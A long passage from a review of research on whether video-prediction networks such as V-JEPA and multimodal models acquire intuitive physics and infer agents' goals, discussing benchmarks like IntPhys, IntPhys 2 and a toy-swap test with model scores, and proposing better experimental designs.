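V-JEPA is trained to fill in hidden regions of the frame, but these tests require it to predict the future. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each training clip, so that the network had to predict the future during training, it did slightly worse on the tests. Hiding patches at random lowered accuracy by only about five points. The exact prediction task therefore seems to matter little for physical events. It might matter more for goals, because a network that is shown where a hand ends up has less need to infer where the hand is going.

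### Surprise at impossible events

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired videos that it had not been trained on. In each pair, one video shows a possible event and the other an impossible one. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which is trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did two multimodal models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which were asked to pick the impossible video.

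The next table breaks down the average accuracy, in percent, of five copies of a smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos and twenty untrained copies.

| Expectation | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Objects fall when dropped | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
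| Lifeless objects don't change their motion by themselves | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training gave no reliable advantage in tests of solidity, collisions or constant colour. Solidity matters for expectations about agents because an observer has to know that walls stop things to expect an agent to go around one. An observer who knows that lifeless objects don't change course by themselves can also treat a spontaneous turn as evidence of an agent. V-JEPA's score of 62% is weak evidence that it has this expectation about lifeless objects.

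InfLevel-lab's gravity and solidity tests, like the toy swap, depend on information shown earlier. For example, the network is first shown whether a container has a bottom, and needs that information when an object later drops into it. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it can't use the earlier demonstration. A network with this limitation can't use familiarization trials either, unless the whole test fits in its window.

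Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on only 0.1% of the tutorial videos, or 128 hours, and it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, although they repeated those hours until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. A small version with 115 million parameters scored above 85% on IntPhys. The kind of footage mattered more than the amount, since a network trained on short clips of simple hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored barely above chance.

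Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need built-in core knowledge to acquire an intuitive understanding of physics. That is reasonable for some of the expectations they tested. But the core knowledge account also covers agents, and these benchmarks don't test expectations about agents because nothing in them has a goal.

### When the object stays hidden for longer

The same group of researchers at Meta soon produced a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos with realistic scenery, longer occlusions and, in many cases, a moving camera. Each scene has four videos, and an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. For example, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way. A network therefore can't succeed just by finding one kind of movement more surprising. The table compares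 accuracy on the two benchmarks, in percent, using the main set of IntPhys 2.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | Codes for compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

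These are the models' best results over a range of settings, so they somewhat favor the models. V-JEPA 2 did worse than V-JEPA on the original benchmark, although it is newer and was trained on far more footage. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports more than a million hours.

Limited memory probably explains much of the failure on IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues plotted V-JEPA's surprise over time for one simple scene in which a ball rolls behind an obstacle. Surprise rose when the ball appeared and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. To tell them apart at that point, the model would have needed information from almost 200 frames earlier. They also report that V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did best with windows of less than three seconds, which are too short for most of the videos.

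Cosmos scored about 85% on IntPhys when Bordes and colleagues compared its predicted codes with the actual ones, but it was at chance when they converted its predictions back into pixels. The same network can therefore seem to have or lack an expectation depending on how researchers measure its error. This is another reason for caution about Video-RNN's failure on BIB's preference task, where the surprise score came from pixels.

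### Training on what infants see

Footage from an infant's viewpoint might teach more than tutorials and sports clips, which differ from an infant's experience. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. This network scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, 53% for a VideoMAE trained on SAYCam, and 54% for the V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials.

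Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements. Their suggestion recalls the debate about whether infants learn about goals by reaching for things themselves. But comparing these networks gives little evidence about the effect of training data, because they all scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had done well on the original IntPhys, but its score on IntPhys 2 doesn't set it apart from the others.

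The SAYCam network also trained very little. *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, by Xu and Cai, reports that it trained on about 467,000 short clips in total, or roughly 260 hours. That is less than one pass through the data, and about a thousandth of the training that Garrido and colleagues gave their 128-hour network. Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera footage, for the equivalent of about 1,500 hours. Its accuracy on IntPhys rose from about 50% to the mid-50s. Nobody has yet trained a network on infants' footage for as long as the successful V-JEPA models trained on other videos, so it isn't clear whether the footage or the short training explains the poor results.

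### What the error responds to

All these scores pool a network's errors over much of the video, which Xu and Cai criticize. They instead marked the frame where each pair of videos first differs and the patches that contain the object in only one of the two videos, and compared the networks' errors only there.

The verdict often changed. For an early version of the BabyView network, they compared the two methods on 150 pairs from a benchmark called Physical Concepts:

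| | Correct at the event | Wrong at the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

The methods disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of these, the network got the right answer only because of errors elsewhere in the video. But the network scored below 50% by either method, and by the end of training the methods agreed on about 89% of pairs. The 28.7% therefore shows how far the methods can diverge and shouldn't be used to correct other networks' scores.

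The effect on the other networks varied. On tests of whether objects move along continuous paths, the SAYCam network's accuracy fell from about 80% when measured over the whole video to 54% when measured at the event, while the accuracy of a large V-JEPA trained on two million ordinary videos rose from about 68% to 73%. Xu and Cai's results therefore cast more doubt on the small networks' apparent successes than on V-JEPA's success in general. But all four networks they tested scored below 50% by both methods on whether objects keep moving in the same direction, which weakens the already slight evidence that V-JEPA expects this of lifeless objects.

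Error measured in the right place can still have the wrong cause. In one IntPhys example, three of the networks had a larger error at the marked patches in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this may be because an object was moving there only in the possible video.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested for this kind of confusion. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only over the opening. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. A researcher who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model had learned that objects need support,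 but the platform result points to the opposite conclusion. The model may simply have predicted that the ball would keep moving as before.

Other changes that should have been irrelevant also affected the error. In clips of colliding and falling objects, repeating a single still frame usually gave a higher error than the original moving clip. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. Both effects matter for tests with agents because an agent that arrives sooner stands still for longer, and two objects of different colours may not be equally easy to predict.

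Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations to distinguish possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. It was right 57.9% of the time on new scenes, compared with 49.2% for a classifier trained on VideoMAEv2's representations. A network's representations can thus contain information about an event even if its prediction error is a poor guide to that event, which is a reason to study both.

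### Indirect evidence about people

Ordinary footage is full of people pursuing goals, so a video predictor very likely learns something about what they do. The best-known evidence comes from action anticipation, a task in which a model receives video that stops just before a person's next action and must predict that action. *World Models* (2026), a survey of predictive networks, reports that V-JEPA 2 reached a recall-at-5 of 39.7 on Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of head-camera recordings of people cooking. This means the correct action was among the model's top five predictions about 40% of the time. To get these predictions, researchers freeze the video network and train a small additional network on its representations, using labelled examples of actions.

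Predicting a person's next action from video is hard because so many actions are possible, but a model could do it without any concept of a goal. Someone who has just opened a fridge will often take out milk, and someone holding a knife over an onion will probably cut it. To predict these actions, a model only has to recognize the situation and have learned what usually comes next. It could predict in the same way that a washing machine will spin after it rinses.

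Goal attribution makes a different prediction when repeating the routine would no longer achieve the goal. Suppose a cook has twice reached for the blue mug on the left, and someone then swaps it with a white mug on the right. A model that has learned the cook's goal should expect the next reach to go to the right. Epic-Kitchens doesn't isolate such moments, and they are hard to find from its labels, because "take mug" is correct whichever mug the cook takes.

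With less than 62 hours of additional robot video, V-JEPA 2 can help a robot arm plan its movements. People supply the goal and the network predicts the effects of possible actions, so this doesn't show that it can work out what anyone else wants.

Video generators are the other large family of models trained on ordinary footage, though their training also relies on text. *SVBench* tested eight of them on generating scenes based on psychological experiments. One task, detour reaching, involves getting around an obstacle to reach an object. Sora 2 Pro scored 68.6%, Veo 3.1 62.9% and the weakest model, LTX-1.0, 17.1%. A multimodal model scored each video by answering five yes-or-no questions, one of which was whether the video looked plausible. Each task had only nine prompts, so the gap between the top two models amounts to two or three answers.

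The detour task comes closest to testing the efficiency expectation, but each video starts from a written description, so the model can draw on what people have written about reaching. The task also has no familiarization trials and no comparison with an inanimate object. In addition, a model could generate a sensible detour without treating a needless one as unlikely.

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven video generators could infer what a person would do from a picture and a description of what the person wants, believes or has noticed. The description didn't mention any action. The share of videos showing the right action ranged from 11.9% for LTX-2.3 to 59.5% for Veo 3.1. A common mistake was to show people acting on the true state of the scene instead of their false belief about it.

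The scores are low partly because the person in some videos does nothing relevant, so they don't only reflect wrong ideas about minds. More importantly, the benchmark gives the model a mental state and tests whether it produces the right action, whereas an infant in the toy swap sees the action and has to infer the goal. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a generator can infer goals from movement.

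### What a decisive test would need

A better test could use existing networks and simple videos. The network should be a generic predictor trained on silent footage, with no further training on the test animations. The agent should be an unfamiliar shape, since a network might have learned a lot about hands and nothing about agents in general. Repeating the test with a real hand would show whether the network had learned something narrower about people.

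The first practical obstacle is that BIB's episodes are too long for these networks' memory. However, Bordes and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2 with windows of up to 48 frames at six frames per second, or eight seconds, which is enough for one short approach to an object, a swap and a second approach. One familiarization trial may be sufficient, since Hein and Diepold's transformer did almost as well with one as with eight. Researchers should also check that the network remembers the first approach, for example by changing the shape's colour after the swap and measuring whether the network's surprise increases. A network that has forgotten the first approach could fail the test even if it has a concept of goals.

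Some movements are harder to predict than others, as Hristov and colleagues found with the falling ball. Showing the same two test videos after two different histories solves this problem. Suppose a red block is on the left and a blue block is on the right. In one history, the shape goes left to the red block, and in the other it goes right to the blue block. The blocks then swap places, and the shape goes either left to the blue block or right to the red block. The errors below are invented.

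| Before the swap | Test: goes left, to blue | Test: goes right, to red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went left, to red | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Went right, to blue | 0.47 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the network is more surprised when the shape switches to the blue block, so it appears to have passed the toy-swap test. But in the second row it is more surprised when the shape stays with blue. This network finds all movements to the left harder to predict. To remove that bias, one can average the difference between the unexpected and expected outcomes over both histories:

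Object preference = ½ × [(0.45 − 0.42) + (0.40 − 0.47)] = −0.02

The result is negative, so the network predicts that the shape will return to the same place. Pairwise accuracy would not have shown this, because one correct pair and one incorrect pair give 50%. Researchers could apply Xu and Cai's method here too, measuring only the areas where the shape appears in one of the two videos.

The inanimate control repeats all four combinations with a shape that starts moving only when something hits it. As in the 2024 benchmark with the spinner, a screen should hide how the movement starts in the test scene, so that the test videos are identical. A network that distinguishes agents from objects should have a clearly positive object preference for the self-moving shape and a much smaller one for the shape that moves only when hit.

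Treger and Ullman have already made videos of a similar swap, 100 with animate actors and 100 with inanimate ones, for a study of 200 people. But the animate actors are again recognizable figures, so a predictor could rely on what it has learned about girls and dogs. Replacing the actors with plain shapes that differ only in how they start moving would prevent this.

A test of the efficiency expectation needs a similar contrast. The test could put a wall in the way, since a rolling ball should hit the wall and an agent should go around it, whereas both can take a straight path across open ground. V-JEPA's poor results on solidity and collisions suggest that it might fail this test because it hasn't learned that walls block movement, so researchers would have to test that separately.

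I expect current versions of V-JEPA to fail the toy swap even if their window were long enough for the test. A three-second training clip rarely shows the same person reaching twice for an object that has moved in between, so remembering what someone wanted a moment ago does little to reduce the training error. A fairer trial of spontaneous acquisition would train the network on clips lasting minutes, in which people put things down, look for them and pick them up again somewhere else. If several different networks trained this way passed with unfamiliar shapes and treated the inanimate ones differently, they would meet the criteria for spontaneous acquisition. If they passed the checks on memory and walls but still failed the toy swap, that would be the first good evidence that watching ordinary events is not enough for networks of this kind.

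## Large multimodal models asked what an agent will do next

The toy-swap test has not yet been run on video predictors, but it has been run on large multimodal models. These models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from text together with images or video, and can answer questions about what is shown to them. Researchers can therefore show a model the start of a video and ask what will happen next, instead of measuring surprise.

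A multimodal model's answer to a question is a different kind of evidence from looking time or prediction error, because the model can draw on what people have written about how agents behave, possibly including descriptions of Woodward's experiment. This makes a success harder to interpret. A failure would be more striking than one by a model trained only to predict video, which learns without such text.

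### Woodward's test with icons

In March 2026, Treger and Ullman, who also trained networks with and without animacy labels, published tests of eight multimodal models and 200 adults. In the videos with an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, two objects appear at the top of the screen, and the actor enters from the bottom and goes to one of them. The screen turns grey, and the objects reappear with their places swapped. The viewer then chooses which of two pictures is more likely to come next. One shows the actor at the object it went to before, which is now in a new place, and the other shows it at the original place, where the other object now is.

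In the inanimate videos, the actor is something like a ball. A pendulum pushes it to one side, where it stops near one of the objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer makes the same kind of choice. As in Treger and Ullman's training experiments, the correct answer is the same object for animate actors and the original place for inanimate ones.

Each adult watched one video. The models received all 200 videos as still frames, at two frames per second and up to ten frames per video. They had to choose a picture, explain the choice and name an object they had seen. The first two columns of figures below are Treger and Ullman's results, in percent. The last two are new calculations from those results.

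| Observer | Animate: correct | Inanimate: correct | Inanimate: chose the object | Difference in choosing the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 75 | 81 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | 51 | −3 |
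| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | 53 | −12 |

The last column answers a question that the accuracies obscure, which is whether an observer treats the two kinds of actor differently:

Difference = P(chooses the object | animate) − P(chooses the object | inanimate)

An observer that always chose the place would be right about every ball and wrong about every girl. Its difference would be zero because it would give the same answer for both.

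Claude Opus 4.6 shows why this matters. It chose the object for only 37 of the 100 animate actors, compared with 75 for people. Treger and Ullman tested such gaps by dividing them by the variation one would expect from chance:

z = (0.75 − 0.37) / √[0.56 × 0.44 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 5.4

Here 0.56 is the share of object choices when people and the model are pooled. If both had the same tendency to choose the object, a gap this large would occur about once in 16 million experiments, so the model does choose it less often than people do. But the model chose the object for only 6 inanimate actors. The same test comparing 37 with 6 gives a z of 5.3, so the model also clearly distinguishes between the two kinds of actor.

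Claude Opus 4.6 favours places much more heavily than people do overall, but it adjusts its expectations to whether the actor is animate almost as much as they do. Its odds of favouring the object were about 9 times as high for an animate actor as for an inanimate one, compared with about 13 times for people.

The four models at the bottom of the table show no reliable difference. Even the −12 for Gemini 3.1 Flash could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.7). GPT-4o leaned towards the place for both kinds of actor, and the other three had no strong preference.

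Treger and Ullman also asked the models whether each actor was animate, and the answers were right 98% of the time on average. Yet five of the eight models chose the object for animate actors in only 35% to 53% of the videos. Treger and Ullman conclude that the models recognize animacy but don't use it to predict behaviour. The differences support this for four of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 does use animacy in its predictions, though not often enough to overcome its tendency to choose places.

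The differences could also come from the pendulum, which appears only in the inanimate videos. A pendulum that has pushed a ball to the left will probably push it left again, so a model could get these videos right by reasoning about the push or just by learning to associate pendulums with repetition. Swapping the causes would separate these explanations, with one set of videos showing the pendulum pushing a girl and another showing a ball that starts moving by itself.

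The correct answers are also the ones adults give. Treger and Ullman put infants' performance with animate actors at about 75%. They report that infants in Woodward's original experiments were close to chance with inanimate actors, and that the preference for places develops later. An infant-like observer would therefore choose the object about 75% of the time for animate actors and 50% for inanimate ones. GPT-5.2 comes closest, with 84% and 42%. Qwen 3.5 Plus is the most accurate model, but its answers look more like an adult's. The comparison is rough because the infants' figures come from where they looked, not from a choice between pictures.

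### Intentions and points of view

Older models did well when researchers asked about intentions in a single picture. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, tested 37 models on two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 questions about what people in ambiguous everyday scenes are trying to do. PerspectBench adapts a classic task in which a child works out how a miniature mountain landscape looks from someone else's position. It uses cans instead of mountains and a doll as the other viewer.

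Every model scored above chance (25%) on intentions, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. None scored above chance (29%) on the doll's perspective. Larger models did better on intentions but not on perspective, and models' scores on the two sets were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

These questions require less than a toy swap does, because a model doesn't have to track what a particular person chose earlier. If a picture shows a man at a door reaching for an umbrella, a model can answer that he wants to stay dry because that is what umbrellas are for. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that pictures like those in IntentBench may be common in the models' training data, while displays of cans and dolls are rare.

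In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast on CoreCognition, a larger benchmark with 1,503 questions on twelve concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Intentions | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 43.1 |
| o1 | 87.5 | 55.2 |
| QVQ-72B | 30.7 | 83.3 |

Seven of the thirty models whose scores Li and colleagues list individually have the reversed pattern shown in the last row, and most of the seven are models trained to reason before answering. But Li and colleagues also report that such models did worse on perspective than their counterparts without that training. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so the contrast between intentions and perspective is less certain than it appears from GPT-4o's scores.

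Li and colleagues conclude that models master abilities that develop late in humans and lack those that develop early. For goals, this conclusion depends on their ordering of the abilities, which follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages and puts the understanding of intentions in the last one. But infants in their first year already expect agents to pursue objects. The benchmark's questions about intentions are harder than the infants' test, and a high score on those questions doesn't establish that a model has the simpler expectation.

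Their most useful contribution for testing goals is a check for shortcuts. They took 45 questions from the benchmark and altered each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model with the concept should get both versions right. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, as if they were still answering about the familiar picture. The result covers several concepts and is not specific to intentions, but the toy swap works on the same principle.

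Zhang, Sun and colleagues (August 2026) tested perspective-taking again, with nine newer models, in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Their scenes show three coloured blocks of different sizes on a table. A screen hides one of them, say the largest, from a figure called the director, who sits on the far side. The director asks the model to move the largest block. The right choice is the medium block, because it is the largest one the director can see.

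The models were right 71.3% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see. But when they had to choose the block to move without reasoning first, they were right 12.0% of the time and chose the hidden block 77.8% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve scenes right, and seven of the other eight models got none. Accuracy rose to 59.3% when the models first had to list what the director could see.

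A model can answer a direct question about another viewer and still fail to use the answer, which resembles what Treger and Ullman found with animacy. In CoreCognition, describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than six points, which also suggests that models don't always use what they have learned. People make the same mistake in the director task. In a related experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and young children 52%.

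### Goals from motion alone

Zhang and colleagues tested the same nine models on clips that are closer to the infants' animations. The twelve silent clips, each about twenty seconds long, show two triangles, and psychologists developed them to study how people attribute mental states. In some clips, one triangle chases or follows the other. In others, one persuades, mocks or tricks the other, and in the rest both drift at random. The models described each clip, and three language models rated from 0 to 5 how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

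The models' descriptions of the clips about persuasion and trickery averaged 2.31 for intention. In an earlier study, human raters had given typical adults' descriptions 4.3 and autistic adults' descriptions 2.9. The models averaged 1.97 on the chasing clips, where their descriptions were close to those of typical adults in both intention and accuracy, and 0.92 on the clips of random movement. They therefore attributed more intention to chasing than to random movement, much as people do, and fell short mainly on clips in which one triangle influenced the other's mind.

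Autistic adults also attribute about as much intention to the chasing triangles as other adults do. This fits Csibra and Gergely's argument that an observer can understand action in terms of goals without attributing mental states. If they are right, the chasing clips are the ones relevant to infants' expectations. The models' deficit on those clips is small.

This result is less impressive because the average scores hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues gave four of the models the clips in reverse. Playing a clip backwards can turn an approach into a retreat, so an observer who is following goals should often describe the reversed clip differently. The models may have been labelling the general look of the movement. The format probably encouraged this, because the models saw each clip as a single picture with sixteen stills in a grid. Five of the nine models ranked the three kinds of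 clip in the expected order of intention when the stills were numbered, but none did when the stills had no numbers.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) uses animations of two trapezoids in a space with walls, movable circles and a coloured landmark in each corner. Each trapezoid is an agent with one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping the other agent away from a place. The viewer has to identify both goals and decide whether the agents' relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial. People identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships.

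The researchers compared people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a network trained on the animations, and with SIMPLE, the inverse planner that others have compared with brain responses. SIMPLE proposes a hypothesis about what each agent wants, how strong it is and how the two are related. It then simulates what would happen if the hypothesis were true, including collisions and tugs-of-war, and compares the simulated positions ŝ with the observed positions s:

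P(observed movement | hypothesis) = exp(−β Σ ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖)

With β set to 0.05, every additional 20 units of total error make a hypothesis less likely by a factor of about 2.7. SIMPLE keeps fifteen hypotheses at once and revises them over six rounds, concentrating on the part of the video where each one fits worst.

SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other alternatives were all below 0.6. SIMPLE was also the most accurate model, although it identified only 59% of goals when the agents competed for the same object, compared with 76% for people.

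The comparison favours SIMPLE, which works from the positions of everything in the scene, whereas Gemini has to extract them from the video. SIMPLE's simulator also follows the same rules as the animations. Gemini's instructions helped it by listing every possible goal and identifying the trapezoids as creatures, so it did not have to discover which things were agents.

Ying and colleagues also tested an inverse planner without the physics. It had the concept of a goal built in, yet it identified only 35% of goals even when the two agents were acting independently. An observer can't tell whether an agent is trying to push a circle to a corner without knowing whether the agent is strong enough to push it. A low score on these animations can therefore reflect a poor grasp of physics, even if the observer understands goals.

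### Models from the second half of 2026

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent broad test. Its 522 questions about photographs and videos are easy for most adults but require inferring something the picture doesn't show. For example, one question is why a person in a video stops running after a bus. The models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion the question's author set. The table shows some of the results for 25 models, in percent. The social questions cover intentions and beliefs as well as roles and norms.

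| | All questions | Social questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0 | 27.3 |

Social questions were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models, but progress is fast. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 19 points higher on these questions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

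These scores are not directly comparable to the much higher 84% and 85% of the best models on the toy swap, because guessing scores 50% there and very little here. The tests also require different abilities, since someone can expect a girl to follow the cake she chose before without knowing why a stranger has stopped running. Nobody appears to have tested models from the second half of 2026 on the toy swap. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as adults on Treger and Ullman's version, so the newer models would probably pass it, and the test with the pendulum and the self-moving ball would be more informative.

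*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children, using answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. In one of its six tasks, models and children answered questions about what the characters in illustrated stories believe and feel. For each question, the study compared how often a model chose each answer with how often children of a given ability chose it. Larger models best matched abler children and the smallest models matched less able children, so weaker models tend to make children's mistakes on these stories. The resemblance may not extend to infants' first expectations about goals, because the children are much older than Woodward's infants and the stories rely on language.

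### Whether the models see well enough

A model can't infer what an agent wants if it misses what the agent did, and there is good evidence that multimodal models see poorly. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities such as tracking and telling similar shapes apart, found models far behind people. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers in their test and attributed 53% to errors in perception, even though they had rejected questions that depended on eyesight alone. For questions about intentions and beliefs, the most common cause of error was a missed visual cue (39%), while misreading the intention itself accounted for 23%.

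Better access to the pictures also helps. GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos rose by 17.9 points when it received up to 500 frames instead of 10. On a subset of the questions, Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7% when it could use tools to inspect the material repeatedly. Its score on the social questions rose by 22.1 points, though its understanding of people had presumably not changed. With tools, the best combination reached 59.3%, still below people.

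In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the failure poor perception can explain. They tested 27 models on questions about real videos. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%, and people averaged 90.6%. For 200 of the questions, the researchers wrote a second question about something a viewer has to see to answer the first, such as which objects are present or what action takes place. They tested seven models on these pairs. Six answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the second questions correctly, which was 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points better than on the originals. The smallest model did equally badly on both.

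Recognizing the right things was therefore not enough. When Gu and colleagues sorted 300 errors by type, mistakes about where and when something happened were the most common (28.8%), while failures to recognize something made up 12.1%. A defender of the models could still call many of the mistakes about where and when perceptual, because seeing also involves following things from one moment to the next, which a question about a single element doesn't test.

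Gu and colleagues trained copies of one model on either 1,409 questions about intentions or the same number about physical changes. Training on intentions raised scores by 7.3 points on questions about intentions and 1.4 points on questions about physical changes. Training on physical changes raised them by 4.3 and 6.0 points, respectively. If the model were held back only by poor vision, the subject of the training questions should have mattered less.

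Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler control in the director task by removing the screen, so that the director could see every block and "largest" meant the largest of them all. All seven models tested on this version chose the right block in all twelve scenes, although six of them had done so in one scene or none in the original. Those six could therefore identify the blocks and interpret "largest", but in the original they had failed to take account of the director's view.

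On the toy swap, a model that hadn't seen or remembered the first approach would have to guess, and would score about 50% with both kinds of actor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen VL Max fit this pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Flash may too. Claude Opus 4.6 got 94% of the inanimate videos right, so it can't have been guessing, and its answers must have depended on which side the ball had gone to. It may still have lost track of which object was on that side. Treger and Ullman asked for the name of any object in the video, which doesn't test this. Asking the model which object the girl chose, and where that object is now, would show whether it had lost track.

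On current evidence, poor visual perception probably accounts for much of the models' trouble with crowded real footage and for some of the weaker models' toy-swap scores. It does not explain as well the strong preference for places in a model that can evidently follow these simple videos.

### Whether the concept came from text

A different objection applies to the successes. People already have a concept of agents, and the text these models train on reflects it. A model that expects a girl to pursue the cake may be applying something it read about people. If so, its success is weak evidence that a model could learn the same thing by watching the world.

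Text supplies the concept of an agent by explicitly describing what people want and why they act, and by treating animate and inanimate things differently in its grammar. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews linguistic research on how animacy affects word order and case endings in many languages, and readers are more likely to take an animate noun as the one doing the action. A network that learns to predict text well has to pick up these patterns, even if no sentence explains them.

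*Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained only on text, with no visual evidence of motion, learn to distinguish animate from inanimate things. They assign higher probability to sentences that respect the distinction. They assign low probability to a sentence that treats a lifeless thing as alive, such as one about a teapot falling in love, which people also find surprising. If the story continues that way, such sentences become less unexpected for both models and people.

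The objection that a model's expectations come from text also applies to tests that require a picture. When Guo and colleagues withheld the photographs and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so the model could answer few of the questions from their wording alone. But a model can need the picture to know that a girl went to the cake and still rely on text for the idea that girls go back for cake. Models often seem to rely on text where they can. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of questions about characters in short films. Video generally improved the models' scores, but the models struggled to combine it with the other information they had.

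Text is part of the world, so a model that extracts the concept of an agent from text has still learned it by prediction. This counts against the idea that programmers have to build the concept in. It gives little support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, though, because that hypothesis is about learners that arrive at a concept separately, and these models learned from text written by people who already had the concept. Agreement among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus also adds little, because their makers all rely heavily on human-written text.

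Several models called the girl animate but did not expect her to follow her object. Inheriting a concept from text is therefore evidently not enough to produce an expectation about moving icons. The stronger models have something more, which they might have gained from the images and videos in their training or from a greater ability to reason with what they had read. We can't tell which from the published scores.

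Unfamiliar shapes would make the test harder but wouldn't rule out that a model relies on what it learned from text. If a shape starts moving by itself, the model could use text it was trained on, which says that such things are usually alive, to predict that the shape will pursue its goal. A video predictor trained on silent footage couldn't make the prediction this way.

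## What the networks represent inside

A network might predict that a girl will go back to her cake because the network represents her goal, or because it has learned that moving things return to objects they have visited. Researchers often can't tell which from accuracy alone, but they can learn more from the network's activations, the numbers its parts produce as it processes an input. They have found information about particular agents' goals and beliefs there, but mostly in networks whose training included agents or text. No published study appears to have found a general representation of agents in a network trained on silent video.

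### Readable information and information the network uses

The standard tool is a linear probe. Suppose a network watches animations in which a shape pursues either a red block or a blue one. Researchers record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, x, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

g(x) = w·x + b

is positive when the goal is red and negative when it is blue. The network itself stays as it was. If the probe also works on new animations, that layer contains information about the goal in a simple form. As *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, researchers restrict probes to simple functions to avoid trivial results. A powerful enough probe could work out the goal for itself from a recording of the pixels.

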